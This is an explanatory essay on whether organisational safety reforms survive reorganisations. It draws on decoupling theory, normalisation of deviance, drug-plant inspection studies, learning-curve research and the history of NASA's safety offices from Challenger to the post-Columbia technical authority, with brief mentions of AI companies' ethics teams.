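# Whether safety reforms last after an organisation reorganises its safety team

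## What counts as drifting back after a reorganisation

After an accident or scandal, organisations often adopt a reform to prevent a repeat, such as a safety office, a review board or a rule that nobody may launch without a particular signature. Some years later, the organisation changes its leaders, merges departments or dismisses staff. The reform may continue under another name, it may gradually weaken without anyone deciding that it should, or management may openly cancel it. This has been an issue for space agencies, navies and police forces, and more recently for companies that build AI systems.

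Drifting back can be hard to see from outside an organisation. NASA, the US space agency, had an Office of Reliability and Quality Assurance in the early 1960s, but it had disappeared from the organisation chart by 1963. In 1986, after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, NASA created a new safety office at its headquarters, which stayed on the chart. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), which investigated the loss of a second shuttle, found that the office's head never had the direct authority that the Challenger inquiry had called for. An outsider could have noticed the first office's disappearance by comparing two editions of the chart, but would have needed to know who could give orders to whom to see that the second office's head lacked this authority.

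### Changes to the team and changes to the work

A *reorganisation* is any change in who does safety work, whom they report to or who leads them. This includes mergers, dismissals and dispersal, where a team's members move into other teams. A *purge* is the removal, within a short time and for any motive, of several people who held or defended a safety role. A company-wide round of layoffs can be a purge even if nobody was targeting the safety staff.

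*Reversion* is a return to the practice the reform was meant to replace, whatever the organisation chart looks like. Suppose a reform required an independent engineer to approve each launch. Launching without that approval is reversion, and so is launching with approval from an engineer who is in no position to refuse. *Decay* is gradual reversion without a decision to abandon the reform. A *formal reversal* is an open decision to cancel or weaken the reform. It has a date and usually a named decision-maker, so critics have a specific decision to challenge.

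A *transfer* is a reorganisation after which the same safety work continues elsewhere with the same powers. Keeping the same powers is the harder condition to meet. If a review team moves to a new department with all its staff but loses its veto, the reorganisation is not a transfer.

The same reform can be transferred, then decay, then be formally reversed. A company might dissolve its review board and tell product managers to do the reviews, which it would probably describe as a transfer. If the managers are approving everything within two years, the reform has decayed. If the company then deletes the review requirement from its rulebook, that is a formal reversal, though by then it changes little.

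### The chart and the work

The 1986 NASA office lacked its intended authority from the beginning, so it does not fit neatly under decay. The usual term for its condition is *decoupling*, a gap between an organisation's formal structure and what its staff do. The idea comes from *Institutionalized Organizations*, in which the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that the offices, positions, programmes and policies that exist on paper often have little to do with day-to-day work.

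Meyer and Rowan's everyday example is the No Smoking sign. An organisation needs the sign to avoid a charge of negligence and, in the extreme case, to stop the state from closing the building. The sign serves these purposes even if nobody enforces it. They mention safety departments in the same passage.

The argument is roughly that courts, insurers, legislators and the public come to expect certain structures of any responsible organisation. An organisation that adopts them gains legitimacy, and with it money and some protection from blame. But the expected rules are general, so following them closely often slows or obstructs particular pieces of work. Strict inspection would put every one of those conflicts on record, so managers inspect lightly, keep goals vague and leave specialists to sort things out among themselves. Accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government bodies also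 tend to take credentials and job titles at face value.

If that is right, an organisation under public pressure has especially strong reason to keep its safety department, and the department's survival is weak evidence that its work survives. However, the paper is theoretical. Meyer and Rowan illustrated their propositions largely with schools and hospitals and did not measure how often safety departments exist in name only. They also declined to say that decoupled organisations perform worse overall, since people who feel trusted may put in their best efforts.

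Decoupling does not imply deceit either. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through*, drew on 359 interviews in and around 17 multinational companies. They found that firms facing identical pressures decoupled in different ways and for different reasons, and that when local units responded without coordination, the gap between policy and practice could be intentional or could emerge without being planned. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a paper on product managers who work with generative AI, describes the same gap arising among individuals who have unclear roles, too few resources and incentives that favour other goals.

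Bromley and Powell, in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that the more common gap in modern organisations is between means and ends. Staff follow the policy faithfully, but nobody can tell whether it achieves its purpose. A safety team might review every product on time without making any of them safer. That is a poor result, but it is not reversion, because the staff are doing what the reform prescribed. Bromley and Powell expected such organisations to keep reforming themselves, which would produce many reorganisations that have little to do with anyone abandoning safety.

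A team's survival is limited evidence that its reforms have lasted. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews, mostly with people who did AI ethics work at technology companies. The interviewees generally could not order changes to a product before launch, so they depended on persuasion and personal contacts, which frequent reorganisations disrupted. One intern's team would have appeared on the organisation chart throughout his three-month stay, but it had three bosses in that time, and he could not get the institutional knowledge he needed to avoid repeating old projects. This is one intern's account, but several other interviewees also mentioned frequent reorganisations.

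It is just as easy to read too much into the closure of an office. NASA's reliability work continued after its reliability office disappeared. According to *Chariots for Apollo*, a history of the lunar spacecraft, NASA headquarters contracted General Electric for studies on reliability and quality assurance. NASA's functional plan of the Apollo Program Office included a directorate for the same subject. Whether this amounted to a transfer is less clear, and the organisation chart alone cannot settle it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described the arrangement of the mid-1960s as a decentralised "loose federation" that contractors and project offices ran for themselves, which suggests that the work continued with less independence.

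Reorganisations are also very common. In a review of its first 26 years, NASA called its own restructuring "nearly continuous" and counted the ability to adapt among the reasons for its success. In an agency like that, some reorganisation precedes nearly every failure and nearly every success, so the order of events is weak evidence of cause. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also observed that an organisation's culture can persist through reorganisations and the reassignment of key people. Staff may therefore keep taking old shortcuts after a safety office opens, or keep careful habits for a while after it closes.

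### Central teams and embedded staff

Many safety reorganisations move work between a *central safety team*, a separate unit that does safety work for the whole organisation, and *embedded safety staff*, specialists who work in the teams that build or operate the product. Organisations can have both, and people in the field disagree about the right balance.

Closing a central team is a single event that staff notice and journalists can report, whereas embedded specialists can leave one at a time, or take on other duties, and no single event marks the change. It is also harder to tell who is responsible when many teams share responsibility. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* describes accountability becoming diffuse when nobody has defined who holds which part. But a central team can also exist in name only. A director at a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed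 to consult the company's fairness team, and that a small team could not possibly audit every product.

When a company breaks up its central safety team and announces that safety is now everyone's job, it may have transferred the safety work or reverted to its old practices. Which of these happened depends on whether the embedded staff have time for the work and can still say no.

### What an outsider can check

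Prosecutors face a similar problem when they judge whether a lawbreaking company's compliance programme, its internal system for preventing misconduct, was real or only on paper. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) provides guidance for that judgement. One of its three "fundamental questions" is whether the programme is "adequately resourced and empowered to function effectively". The guidance concerns misconduct, not engineering, but most of its questions apply to safety reforms too. Together with the Columbia findings, it suggests six things to look at.

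- Budget, and who controls it. Prosecutors expect compliance staff to have resources reasonably similar to those of other key functions, according to JD Supra's *DOJ Updates Its Corporate Compliance Programs Guidance*. The size of the budget matters less if the managers under review can cut it. At an AI company the budget includes computing power, without which a safety team cannot run its own tests. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to give the people responsible for risk computational resources as well as staff, money and information, as ASIS International, an association of security professionals, summarised it. The European Commission notes that the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models.

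- Staff numbers. These are often the easiest figures to get and they can mislead, since a team can replace all its experienced people with newcomers and stay the same size. An earlier version of the American guidance, *Evaluation of Corp. Compliance Programs*, adds a better question: who decides on the hiring, pay and dismissal of compliance officers?

- *Stop authority*, the power to halt a launch, release or operation without the consent of those who run it. Closely related is the power to grant waivers, meaning permission to skip a requirement. A written rule is not enough here. NASA officials told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of trouble, and the Board found that this did not match reality.

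- Access to information. Lauren Kootman, an official in the Justice Department's Fraud Section, said that one sign of an effective programme is whether the compliance team can reach all of the company's data, as Compliance Week reported. Information that stays in separate departments weakens the programme, she added, whether by accident or by design. A seat in the meeting is a weaker sign than it looks: safety staff attended the key meetings during Columbia's last flight and were largely silent.

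- Published reports. An outsider can compare editions and see whether they come late, leave out figures or quietly change the standard. The last of these is easier to catch when a company has committed itself beforehand. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the EU code has companies fix their criteria for acceptable risk in advance, so that they cannot adjust them just before a release. Reports can also continue after their useful content has gone. Meyer and Rowan expected decoupled organisations to drop or obscure data on results.

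- Decisions that went against the schedule. The earlier American guidance has prosecutors ask whether compliance concerns ever led the company to stop or modify a specific deal.

The last of these is probably the most telling, because a delayed launch costs money and an organisation is unlikely to delay one for show. An absence of delays is harder to interpret, because a team that has never delayed anything may have met no serious problems, caught them early, or learned not to ask for delays. The record of rejected advice, where available, helps to tell these apart. In a survey of algorithm auditors cited by Ali and colleagues, 80 per cent said they had made recommendations that the audited organisation did not carry out. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), a paper on AI ethics teams, lists weak and unaccountable decision-making among the main obstacles found by earlier research. Where decisions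 are made this way, a long list of completed reviews may be poor evidence of what reached the public.

Establishing drift requires at least two readings of the same sign. The U.S. Department of Justice has prosecutors assess a company's compliance programme as it stood at the time of the offence and again when they decide on charges. The same approach suits safety reforms. An assessor should first check that the reform had changed something, then compare the sign before the reorganisation with the same sign a year or two afterwards.

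### Which cases come to light

Much of this evidence is held by organisations that have no duty to release it. Outsiders mostly learn about a failed safety reform when an accident leads to an inquiry that can demand documents and question staff. The Columbia board traced the history of NASA's safety offices back to 1958 because a shuttle had broken up and killed seven people. Nobody has a reason to write that kind of history about a safety office that did its job for thirty years.

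Accident reports under-record reforms that last, so the famous cases may make reforms look more fragile than they are. The reports also miss reforms that have decayed in organisations that have so far avoided an accident by luck, so nobody can work out from them what share of safety reforms last. Investigators also work backwards from a known disaster, and may give weight to a reorganisation that would have seemed harmless if the flight had landed safely.

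Interviews fill only part of the gap. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 professionals to get 25 interviews. Many who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, and four who agreed to talk refused to be recorded.

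## Why safety reforms decay, and how fast

Researchers need records that cover a whole industry to overcome the limits of accident reports. Such records exist for the drug industry because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves new drugs and inspects the plants that make them. Two of the main studies of decay cover the drug industry. One examines where companies put their effort after a serious error, and the other examines how well plants follow their quality procedures between inspections. Neither tracks a safety team through a reorganisation, although the second covers changes of ownership.

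### Attention after a serious error

Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, asked why organisations that improve after a failure later change back. They built their theory from NASA's two shuttle accidents. In their account, a serious error pushes an organisation towards safety and away from other goals, such as efficiency or innovation. The effect on safety weakens with time and the other goals regain attention. This leads to further errors, which restart the cycle.

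The researchers then tested the theory on all 146 companies that introduced FDA-approved drugs in the United States from 1997 to 2004. About a third of them, 48, had a serious drug error in that period, according to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes*. Serious errors included withdrawing a drug from the market for safety reasons, failing to get FDA approval for a new drug, and having to add a boxed warning, the most prominent kind, to a drug's label.

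The researchers couldn't observe companies' attention directly, so they used patent applications as a sign of attention to innovation, and drug testing and scientific articles connected to new clinical trials as signs of attention to safety. After a serious error, companies applied for significantly fewer patents and did more testing and publishing. The extra caution then declined over time.

This fits the theory, but other explanations are possible. A company that has failed to get a drug approved may need to run more trials to satisfy the FDA. Its testing would then rise even if its managers' priorities had not changed, and fall again once the FDA was satisfied. A company that has withdrawn a profitable drug has less money for research, which could reduce the number of patents it gets. Both measures record effort, so they cannot show whether patients were any safer.

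Polidoro told UT Austin News that no data point in the sample supported the idea that companies can be equally good at two competing goals. That conclusion may not apply to safety reforms in general. Patents and clinical trials both draw on a drug company's research budget, so it would be surprising if companies could easily increase both, but some safety rules cost much less. Chandler also attributes the problem to scarcity in CU Denver Business School's *Study examines why organizations repeat big mistakes* (2016), saying that limited resources make it hard for organisations to focus on safety and profit at once.

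The researchers list reorganisation among the causes of forgetting, along with staff turnover, new executives, changes in culture and complacency. Polidoro, in *Never Again… Until Next Time*, called complacency the most common. When a failure follows a reorganisation, the reform may therefore already have been decaying for years. But a reorganisation could also do damage on its own. In The Daily Texan's *Researchers study shuttle explosions to explain why organizations repeat mistakes* (2016), Polidoro said that a change of structure also changes communication channels, so an organisation can lose a memory that individual employees still have. For example, an engineer who knows why a test exists may move to a department where nobody thinks to ask her.

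Attention can also shift from one hazard to another. *Driven to Distraction*, a paper on natural gas pipelines, used accident reports that operators filed with a US regulator from 2002 to 2012. Operators focused disproportionately on failures caused by human error, and later had fewer of those failures but more from other causes. A reform can therefore last in the area it covers while drawing effort away from other areas, and an assessor who checks only the reformed area will miss this.

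Liu and Triantis simulated the cycle in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors*. In their model, an organisation has a stock of safety knowledge, K, and a level of attention to safety, S. When S is above K, knowledge grows at a rate of (S − K)/Te, where Te is the time learning takes. When S is below K, knowledge shrinks at a rate of (K − S)/Td, where Td is the time forgetting takes. A serious error raises attention, which then erodes, and another error becomes more likely as knowledge falls.

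In this model, past learning does not protect an organisation for long, because knowledge declines towards the level of attention managers are paying now. Liu and Triantis also found that organisations that strongly emphasise safety have fewer errors and so learn less from failure. But they used no new data. Their simulation shows that the cycle follows from the model's assumptions, but not how many real organisations go through it.

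### Compliance between inspections

Anand, Gray and Siemsen (2012), in *Decay, Shock, and Renewal*, studied something closer to daily work: whether drug plants keep following the routines that protect product quality. They used the results of FDA inspections over time. As FDA's *Pharmaceutical Inspections and Compliance* explains, the agency gives each inspection one of three classifications:

- "No action indicated" means that the plant's compliance is acceptable.
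- "Voluntary action indicated" means that inspectors found objectionable practices which the plant can correct by itself.
- "Official action indicated" means that the plant's compliance is unacceptable.

*Better, But for How Long?* (Medical Industry Leadership Institute, 2014) found that adherence to routines tended to decay across the industry it studied, and that inspections halted the decay. The amount of decay varied significantly between plants, and adherence tended to decay less at companies with several plants than at those with only one. The law requires these plants to follow the routines, managers know that inspectors will come, and mistakes can make patients ill. Decay could well be worse in less closely watched industries, though the study did not test that.

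These results are hard to convert into a rate of decline. The statistical model used the logarithm of the time since the last inspection, so it assumes the same change between six months and a year as between one year and two. That form suits a decline that is fast at first and then slows. A later *Erratum* also changed one estimate from −0.037 to 0.037. This estimate describes how the effect of elapsed time varies with a plant's earlier inspection result, so the original table shows that variation in the wrong direction.

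The results on ownership are the most relevant to reorganisation. Mergers appeared to cause decay and acquisitions to halt it. In the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Tendency of operational routines to falter is widespread but fixable*, Anand explained that a merger tends to start a contest over who is in charge and how to do things, while staff worry about their jobs. In an acquisition, a healthier company usually buys a weaker one and may bring better quality control.

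In Anand's interpretation, a reorganisation can strengthen safety work if the people who take over have higher standards and clear authority. But a plant that is doing badly when a buyer arrives might have improved anyway, and a change of ownership is a much larger event than moving a safety team to another department. The study also did not analyse downsizing, as the trade magazine Pharma Manufacturing pointed out, so it provides little evidence about what follows a purge.

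Inspection data are also imperfect because results can depend on the inspector. Research by Macher, also reported in Pharma Manufacturing, found that inspectors became 7 per cent more likely to detect non-compliance after completing the FDA's basic drug course, and that those who had done few drug inspections in the previous 12 months found fewer violations. Some of the apparent change in a plant between two visits may therefore be due to a change of inspector.

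Macher also found that plants with an "official action" result were 13 per cent more likely to face inspection. If inspectors return sooner to the worst plants, the plants with long gaps between inspections will tend to be the better ones, which should hide decay. Anand and his colleagues still found decay, which probably makes the main finding more convincing.

The COVID-19 pandemic offered another test, because the FDA paused onsite inspections for reasons unrelated to any plant's record. *FDA’s lack of onsite inspections may have compromised drug quality, study says* (Eglovitch, 2023) describes an analysis led by the economist Emily Cuddy, which suggested that the pause may have harmed drug quality. The pandemic also disrupted factories in many other ways, so the effect of the missing inspections is difficult to isolate.

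### How fast organisations forget

The best-known figure for how quickly organisations lose knowledge comes from American shipyards that built large numbers of Liberty ships, cargo vessels with a standard design, during the Second World War. *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (Argote, Beckman and Epple, 1990) used production records from these yards to test whether knowledge lasts.

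The usual learning curve counts every ship that a yard has ever built as equally useful experience. Argote and her colleagues let older experience count for less:

K(t) = λ × K(t − 1) + q(t)

Here K(t) is the yard's stock of knowledge in month t, q(t) is its output that month, and λ is the share of last month's knowledge that survives. If λ is 1, the yard loses no knowledge. The study's usually quoted estimate is about 0.75. At that rate, a yard that stopped building ships would keep about 3 per cent of its knowledge after a year (0.75 to the power 12).

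Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, re-examined the same case using data from primary sources in the US National Archives. His estimates of forgetting were much smaller and "may well be zero". The richer data let him account for changes in what the yards were building. A yard that switches to a more difficult ship needs more hours per ship, and a researcher who does not know about the switch could mistake the extra hours for forgetting.

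Thompson (1997) had already questioned how much the yards had learned. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, he found that the rise in output per worker at Calship, one of the largest yards, was strongly associated with more capital equipment and with lower quality. He measured quality by the probability that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to threaten its crew. Someone looking only at productivity would have thought the yard was improving and missed the fall in quality.

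One analysis of shipbuilding therefore puts the loss of knowledge at about 97 per cent a year, and another puts it at possibly zero. Neither figure transfers easily to safety reforms, because shipbuilders used their skills every day, while staff may need a particular safety procedure only once in several years. Knowledge from accidents may also last longer than other knowledge. Liu and Triantis cite Madsen and Desai's research on orbital launches, which found that knowledge from failures decayed more slowly than knowledge from successes. Safety reforms have no established rate of decay, and Broekema (2025), in *Conceptualizing Organizational Forgetting in a Crisis Context*, was still trying to encourage basic research on how organisations forget after crises.

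Forgetting explains only part of the decay, because staff can remember exactly what a safety rule requires and still stop following it. Rasmussen, Vaughan, and Repenning and Sterman each described a way this happens.

### Pressure from cost and workload

In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, modelled everyday work as movement inside a space with three boundaries. If the organisation crosses the economic boundary, it goes out of business. If it crosses the workload boundary, its staff have more to do than they can manage. If it crosses the boundary of safe performance, accidents happen.

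Managers ask for more efficiency to stay away from the economic boundary, and staff look for easier ways to do their jobs to stay away from the workload boundary. Both pressures tend to move the work towards the boundary of safe performance, which is harder to see than the other two. Managers can see from a budget when money is running out, and staff know when they are tired, but nobody gets a regular measure of how close the organisation has come to an accident.

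Reforms decay in small steps. People do a task slightly differently from one day to the next, and they keep the variations that save time or money. Usually nothing goes wrong, because a hazardous system has several layers of protection, and a gap in one has no visible effect while the others hold. Suppose two engineers check the same component, and each becomes less thorough because they expect the other to catch any mistakes. Each shortcut looks safe to the person taking it, but together they leave the component barely checked.

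A safety reform counteracts this movement only while somebody keeps applying it, but people face pressure from cost and workload every day. If a reorganisation removes the people who applied the reform, the work can drift back even if the written rules stay the same and nobody wants them to weaken.

Rasmussen's model helps explain why drift has a direction, but it is much less useful for prediction. It has no units for the distance to a boundary, so a manager cannot use it to work out how much margin is left or how quickly it is shrinking. It is also easy to fit to almost any accident after the event.

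### Normalisation of deviance

*Normalisation of deviance* is the process by which people come to accept repeated departures from a standard because nothing has yet gone wrong. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). It works roughly as follows:

1. A test or an operation produces a result outside the standard, and engineers treat it as a possible danger.
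2. They review the evidence and find a reason to consider the risk acceptable, such as a backup part or a safety margin.
3. Managers formally accept the risk, and the operation goes ahead.
4. It succeeds, and the success becomes evidence in the next review.
5. When a slightly larger departure appears, reviewers compare it with the last one they accepted and no longer with the original standard.

AHRQ, a US government agency for healthcare quality, says in its summary of the book that people interpret a warning to fit what they already believe, rather than treating it as a reason to abandon the belief. People at NASA interpreted damage to the shuttle's rocket seals this way, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board later asked why the agency had kept flying with a known foam problem.

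The reasoning in step 4 is weaker than it looks. If a departure from the standard carries a 2 per cent chance of disaster each time, the chance of ten successes in a row is about 82 per cent (0.98^10), compared with 100 per cent if the departure is perfectly safe. Ten successes are therefore little evidence that a departure is harmless rather than one that will probably cause a disaster within a few dozen attempts.

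In Vaughan's account, engineers and managers mostly followed NASA's procedures for reviewing and accepting risk. This is a problem for any reform that consists of a new review board, because people can normalise deviance through the board itself. Its records would look good, with every meeting held and a written reason for every exception. An assessor would have to compare the exceptions over several years to notice that the standard had loosened.

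A reorganisation could make this better or worse. New staff may assume the current level of risk is normal because they never saw the original standard applied. But they may also ask why the organisation tolerates something the old team had stopped noticing.

Critics can fairly object that organisations have to accept some departures from their standards, and that most are harmless. The dangerous ones are far easier to identify after an accident. Not every organisation drifts. According to the biographical note in Vaughan's *System Effects, Failure, and Repair* (2023), she went on to study air traffic control as a contrasting case, in which the system mostly gets things right.

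### The capability trap

In normalisation of deviance, an organisation learns the wrong lesson from the absence of accidents. It can also learn the wrong lesson from a real improvement in output. *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (Repenning and Sterman, 2002) describes the second error, based on one company's attempts to improve two of its core processes.

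A team's output depends on how many hours it spends producing and how much it produces per hour. Repenning and Sterman called output per hour capability. Capability depends on upkeep, such as maintenance, training and fixing the causes of recurring faults. When output is too low, a manager can move hours into upkeep and wait for capability to improve, or move hours out of upkeep and get more output immediately. The immediate gain makes the second option tempting.

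In an invented example, a team spends 80 per cent of its hours on output and 20 per cent on upkeep. Its capability is steady at 1, so its output is 0.8 a month. The team then spends all its hours on output. Without upkeep, its capability falls by 5 per cent a month, so its output after n months is 0.95 to the power n. The last column of the table shows the running total of the monthly differences from the old output of 0.8.

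| Months after the cut | Monthly output | Total gain or loss so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | +0.15 |
| 2 | 0.90 | +0.25 |
| 3 | 0.86 | +0.31 |
| 4 | 0.81 | +0.32 |
| 5 | 0.77 | +0.30 |
| 8 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| 12 | 0.54 | −0.87 |

For four months the team produces more than it did before, so the cut looks like a success. Output falls below 0.8 in the fifth month. By the eighth month, the team has lost everything it had gained, and after a year its monthly output is about a third lower than when it started.

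The decline is also hard to reverse. Suppose the manager notices the problem in the fifth month and restores the 20 per cent for upkeep. Capability is now 0.77, so output immediately drops to 0.8 times 0.77, or about 0.62, and recovers only as upkeep rebuilds capability. A manager already under pressure over falling output has to accept a further fall before anything improves, and may well push the staff harder instead.

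Repenning and Sterman argued that managers' beliefs make the trap worse. A manager who demands more effort and sees output rise may conclude that the staff had been slacking. The manager does not see that the extra hours were taken from upkeep. When output later falls, the manager may apply more pressure because of the same belief, which takes away the remaining time for upkeep.

Slower decay makes the mistake harder to notice. If capability in the example fell by only 1 per cent a month, output would stay above 0.8 for 22 months. A manager who made the cut and moved to another job within that time would leave a record of higher output, and the successor would get the blame for the decline.

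For a safety team, upkeep might mean training reviewers, updating tests or investigating near misses. Its organisation probably counts product releases every month, but it has no monthly count of the dangerous faults a weakened team would miss. Managers in the invented example get a warning in the fifth month, when the figure falls below 0.8, but in safety work the first clear warning may be an accident.

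The example also assumes that the upkeep was worth doing. But organisations accumulate reviews and paperwork that protect nobody, and a manager who cuts those will see the same early rise in output. Nobody can tell from that rise whether the manager cut useful work.

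## NASA's safety offices from Challenger to Starliner

NASA has reorganised its safety work after each of the three accidents that killed crews in its spacecraft: the Apollo 1 fire in 1967, the loss of Challenger in 1986 and the loss of Columbia in 2003. Unusually, outsiders reviewed the agency's safety organisation several times between the Challenger and Columbia accidents. Their reviews are useful because the reviewers did not know that another shuttle would be lost.

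After the Apollo 1 fire, Congress required NASA to set up safety and reliability offices at its headquarters and at each centre that worked on human spaceflight, but these offices depended for funding on the programmes they were supposed to oversee. Congress also created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which reviews and reports on NASA's safety but cannot stop a launch. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, up to four of the panel's nine members could be NASA employees, though few had been in the years before the board's report.

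### The office that NASA built in 1986

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. President Reagan appointed a commission to investigate, chaired by William Rogers, a former secretary of state. The Rogers Commission described a "silent safety" system that budget cuts had left short of staff, resources, independence and authority. It recommended a new headquarters office for safety, reliability and quality assurance, and NASA's administrator, James Fletcher, created one that July.

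The table compares the Commission's request with what NASA had by 1990, drawing on the history compiled by the Columbia Accident Investigation Board.

| What the Commission asked for | What NASA had |
|---|---|
| An associate administrator in charge, reporting directly to NASA's administrator | An associate administrator in charge of the new office |
| Direct authority over safety throughout the agency | Responsibility for safety policy throughout the agency, without direct authority |
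| Enough staff to oversee the work | Safety offices at the field centres that got most of their money from the activities they checked |
| Independence from other NASA functions and programmes | An independent office at headquarters, but not at the centres |

The head of the new safety office quickly started studies of in-flight problems, overtime, spare-parts shortages, and the shuttle's landing and crew safety systems. But when NASA created the office, it abolished the post of chief engineer, which had carried responsibility for overall safety oversight since the Apollo fire.

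The difference between policy and direct authority matters most when people disagree. Suppose headquarters requires an inspection and a shuttle manager wants to skip it. A safety chief with direct authority can instruct the safety staff at the field centre to refuse. One responsible only for policy can point to the rule, but those staff work for the centre, and the shuttle programme pays for much of their work.

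NASA adopted the most visible part of the recommendation but left out the parts that would have let safety staff say no to a programme manager.

### Warnings between the accidents

In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, concluded that NASA "did not have an independent and effective safety organization". It said NASA had concentrated on making the headquarters safety office independent and had left those at the field centres dependent on programme money. According to the auditors, most NASA safety managers believed central funding would solve the problem. NASA did not adopt central funding, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found the same problems 13 years later.

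Central funding would have stopped a shuttle manager from weakening the shuttle's inspectors by cutting their budget. It would not have guaranteed good safety work, since headquarters can cut a budget too.

NASA next weakened the safety system it had built in 1986. Under the Space Flight Operations Contract of 1996, one company, United Space Alliance, took over most of the work of running the shuttle. The company would manage costs and provide "oversight" of production and safety, while NASA would keep "insight", which meant following the work through reviews and performance figures.

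The contract moved a lot of responsibility for safety out of the government. NASA also dropped tens of thousands of inspections it had required, and lost much of its own safety expertise. Experienced engineers changed jobs, and less experienced ones moved into management. Some of the inspections may have been unnecessary, but NASA was losing the people who could have judged which ones. In the terms used here, this was a reorganisation but not a transfer, because the same contractor was now responsible for both checking safety and controlling costs.

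The damage took time to appear. In November 1996, while NASA was still putting the contract into effect, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel reviewed it and found that the streamlining had not created unacceptable risks. The panel may have been right about the shuttle's condition then, but the loss of years of maintenance and training experience from engineers who had just left would have shown only gradually, as their successors failed to notice problems.

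By 1999 the shuttle had had several close calls, and NASA set up the Shuttle Independent Assessment Team to examine its systems and maintenance. The team reported that:

- the shuttle programme was using past success to justify accepting more risk;
- the desire to reduce costs was eroding its ability to manage risk;
- the safety organisation was not independent enough;
- staff were getting conflicting messages, because managers wanted lower costs and fewer employees while the space station required more flights.

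NASA then formed another team to plan improvements. The recommendations that the Columbia Accident Investigation Board quoted from this team were to remove barriers to communication and build a culture of trust. Those are reasonable aims, but an engineer who communicates well can still lose an argument with the manager who funds her department.

In 2002 a task force supported by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, told NASA that it still had no truly independent safety function with the authority to halt a critical part of a mission. The task force proposed that a shuttle should need three "keys" to be certified as ready to fly, held by NASA, the contractor and an independent safety organisation. The safety organisation could then stop any flight by withholding its key.

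The third key would have provided the authority to stop a flight, which the 1986 office lacked. The Board later said it was not a perfect solution, but agreed that an independent body should be able to stop flight preparations or step in after launch. However, a readiness certificate comes at the end of the process, when refusing is most disruptive. By then, engineers may have spent months working around a requirement that somebody had waived.

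The Columbia Accident Investigation Board chose which earlier reviews to quote knowing that the shuttle had been lost. But the 1990, 1999 and 2002 reviews had all reported before the accident that NASA's safety organisation lacked independence, so hindsight cannot explain their agreement.

### What the Columbia board found

Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch, and hot gas entered through the damage. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's organisation and culture had contributed as much to the accident as the foam had.

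The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's safety staff often accepted critical risks without any supporting analysis, even when they had the tools to do a proper assessment. The Board had expected a vigorous safety organisation that bore little resemblance to the one the Rogers Commission had criticised. NASA had also granted more than 3,000 waivers for components whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and had left more than a third of them unreviewed for ten years.

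Some of the separation between safety and the programme existed only in the written procedures. At the Johnson Space Center in Houston, one official represented the centre, the shuttle programme and the headquarters safety office at important points in the safety process, so the same person could speak for what appeared in the procedures as three checks.

During Columbia's last flight, a group of engineers called the Debris Assessment Team tried to work out how badly the foam had damaged the wing. The Board said the team was well led and had the right expertise. But its charter was unclear, and it had little direct connection to the managers running the mission. The Board considered this weak connection the most compelling reason communication about the debris was so poor.

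The Board judged that NASA's independent checks had eroded slowly and unintentionally, while detailed procedures produced large amounts of data and a consensus that the evidence did not justify. That erosion fits the definition of decay used here, but only for the checks that had once worked.

The Board's main recommendations were about structure, even though it remarked that culture can outlast reorganisations and changes of personnel. It probably focused on structure because structure determines who has to persuade whom. An engineer worried about foam had to convince shuttle managers to act, and those managers also had a launch schedule to keep.

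### Technical authority after Columbia

The Board recommended that NASA create an independent *technical authority*, an office that owns the engineering and safety requirements and alone may waive them. It drew partly on two US Navy programmes, for submarine safety and nuclear reactors. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the new office should:

- set and maintain the technical standards for the shuttle;
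- be the only body that could grant waivers;
- decide which events counted as anomalies;
- own the systems for analysing hazards and possible failures;
- verify independently that a shuttle was ready to launch.

The Board wanted NASA headquarters to fund the office directly and the office to have no responsibility for cost or schedule. It also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own resources and direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff. The Rogers Commission had asked for essentially the same thing 17 years earlier.

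The foam strikes illustrate how the Board's proposal was meant to work. The shuttle's design requirements did not allow foam to hit it, but foam had done so on many flights, and shuttle managers had come to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. Under the proposal, they could not have reclassified it without a waiver from engineers who had no launch date to meet. Those engineers could have refused the waiver until NASA fixed the tank.

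Under Administrator Sean O'Keefe, NASA first put the restored post of chief engineer in charge of an Independent Technical Authority. The chief engineer delegated power to "technical warrant holders", engineers with written authority over a particular system or engineering discipline. The Board had required NASA to plan the authority in detail before the next launch, but not to finish setting it up.

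Michael Griffin, an engineer who became administrator in April 2005, moved the reform into the existing engineering departments at NASA's field centres. He wanted engineers to get their authority from their own managers, up to each centre's director and the chief engineer. Programme managers would report to headquarters along a separate line. A disagreement could then go up both lines until it reached someone senior enough to settle it.

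Griffin reasoned that engineering departments already had most of the expertise and should be accountable for using it. A separate network of warrant holders would have cut across those departments and made it less clear who was responsible for a technical decision. The warrant holders could also have ended up checking other people's work while doing little engineering themselves.

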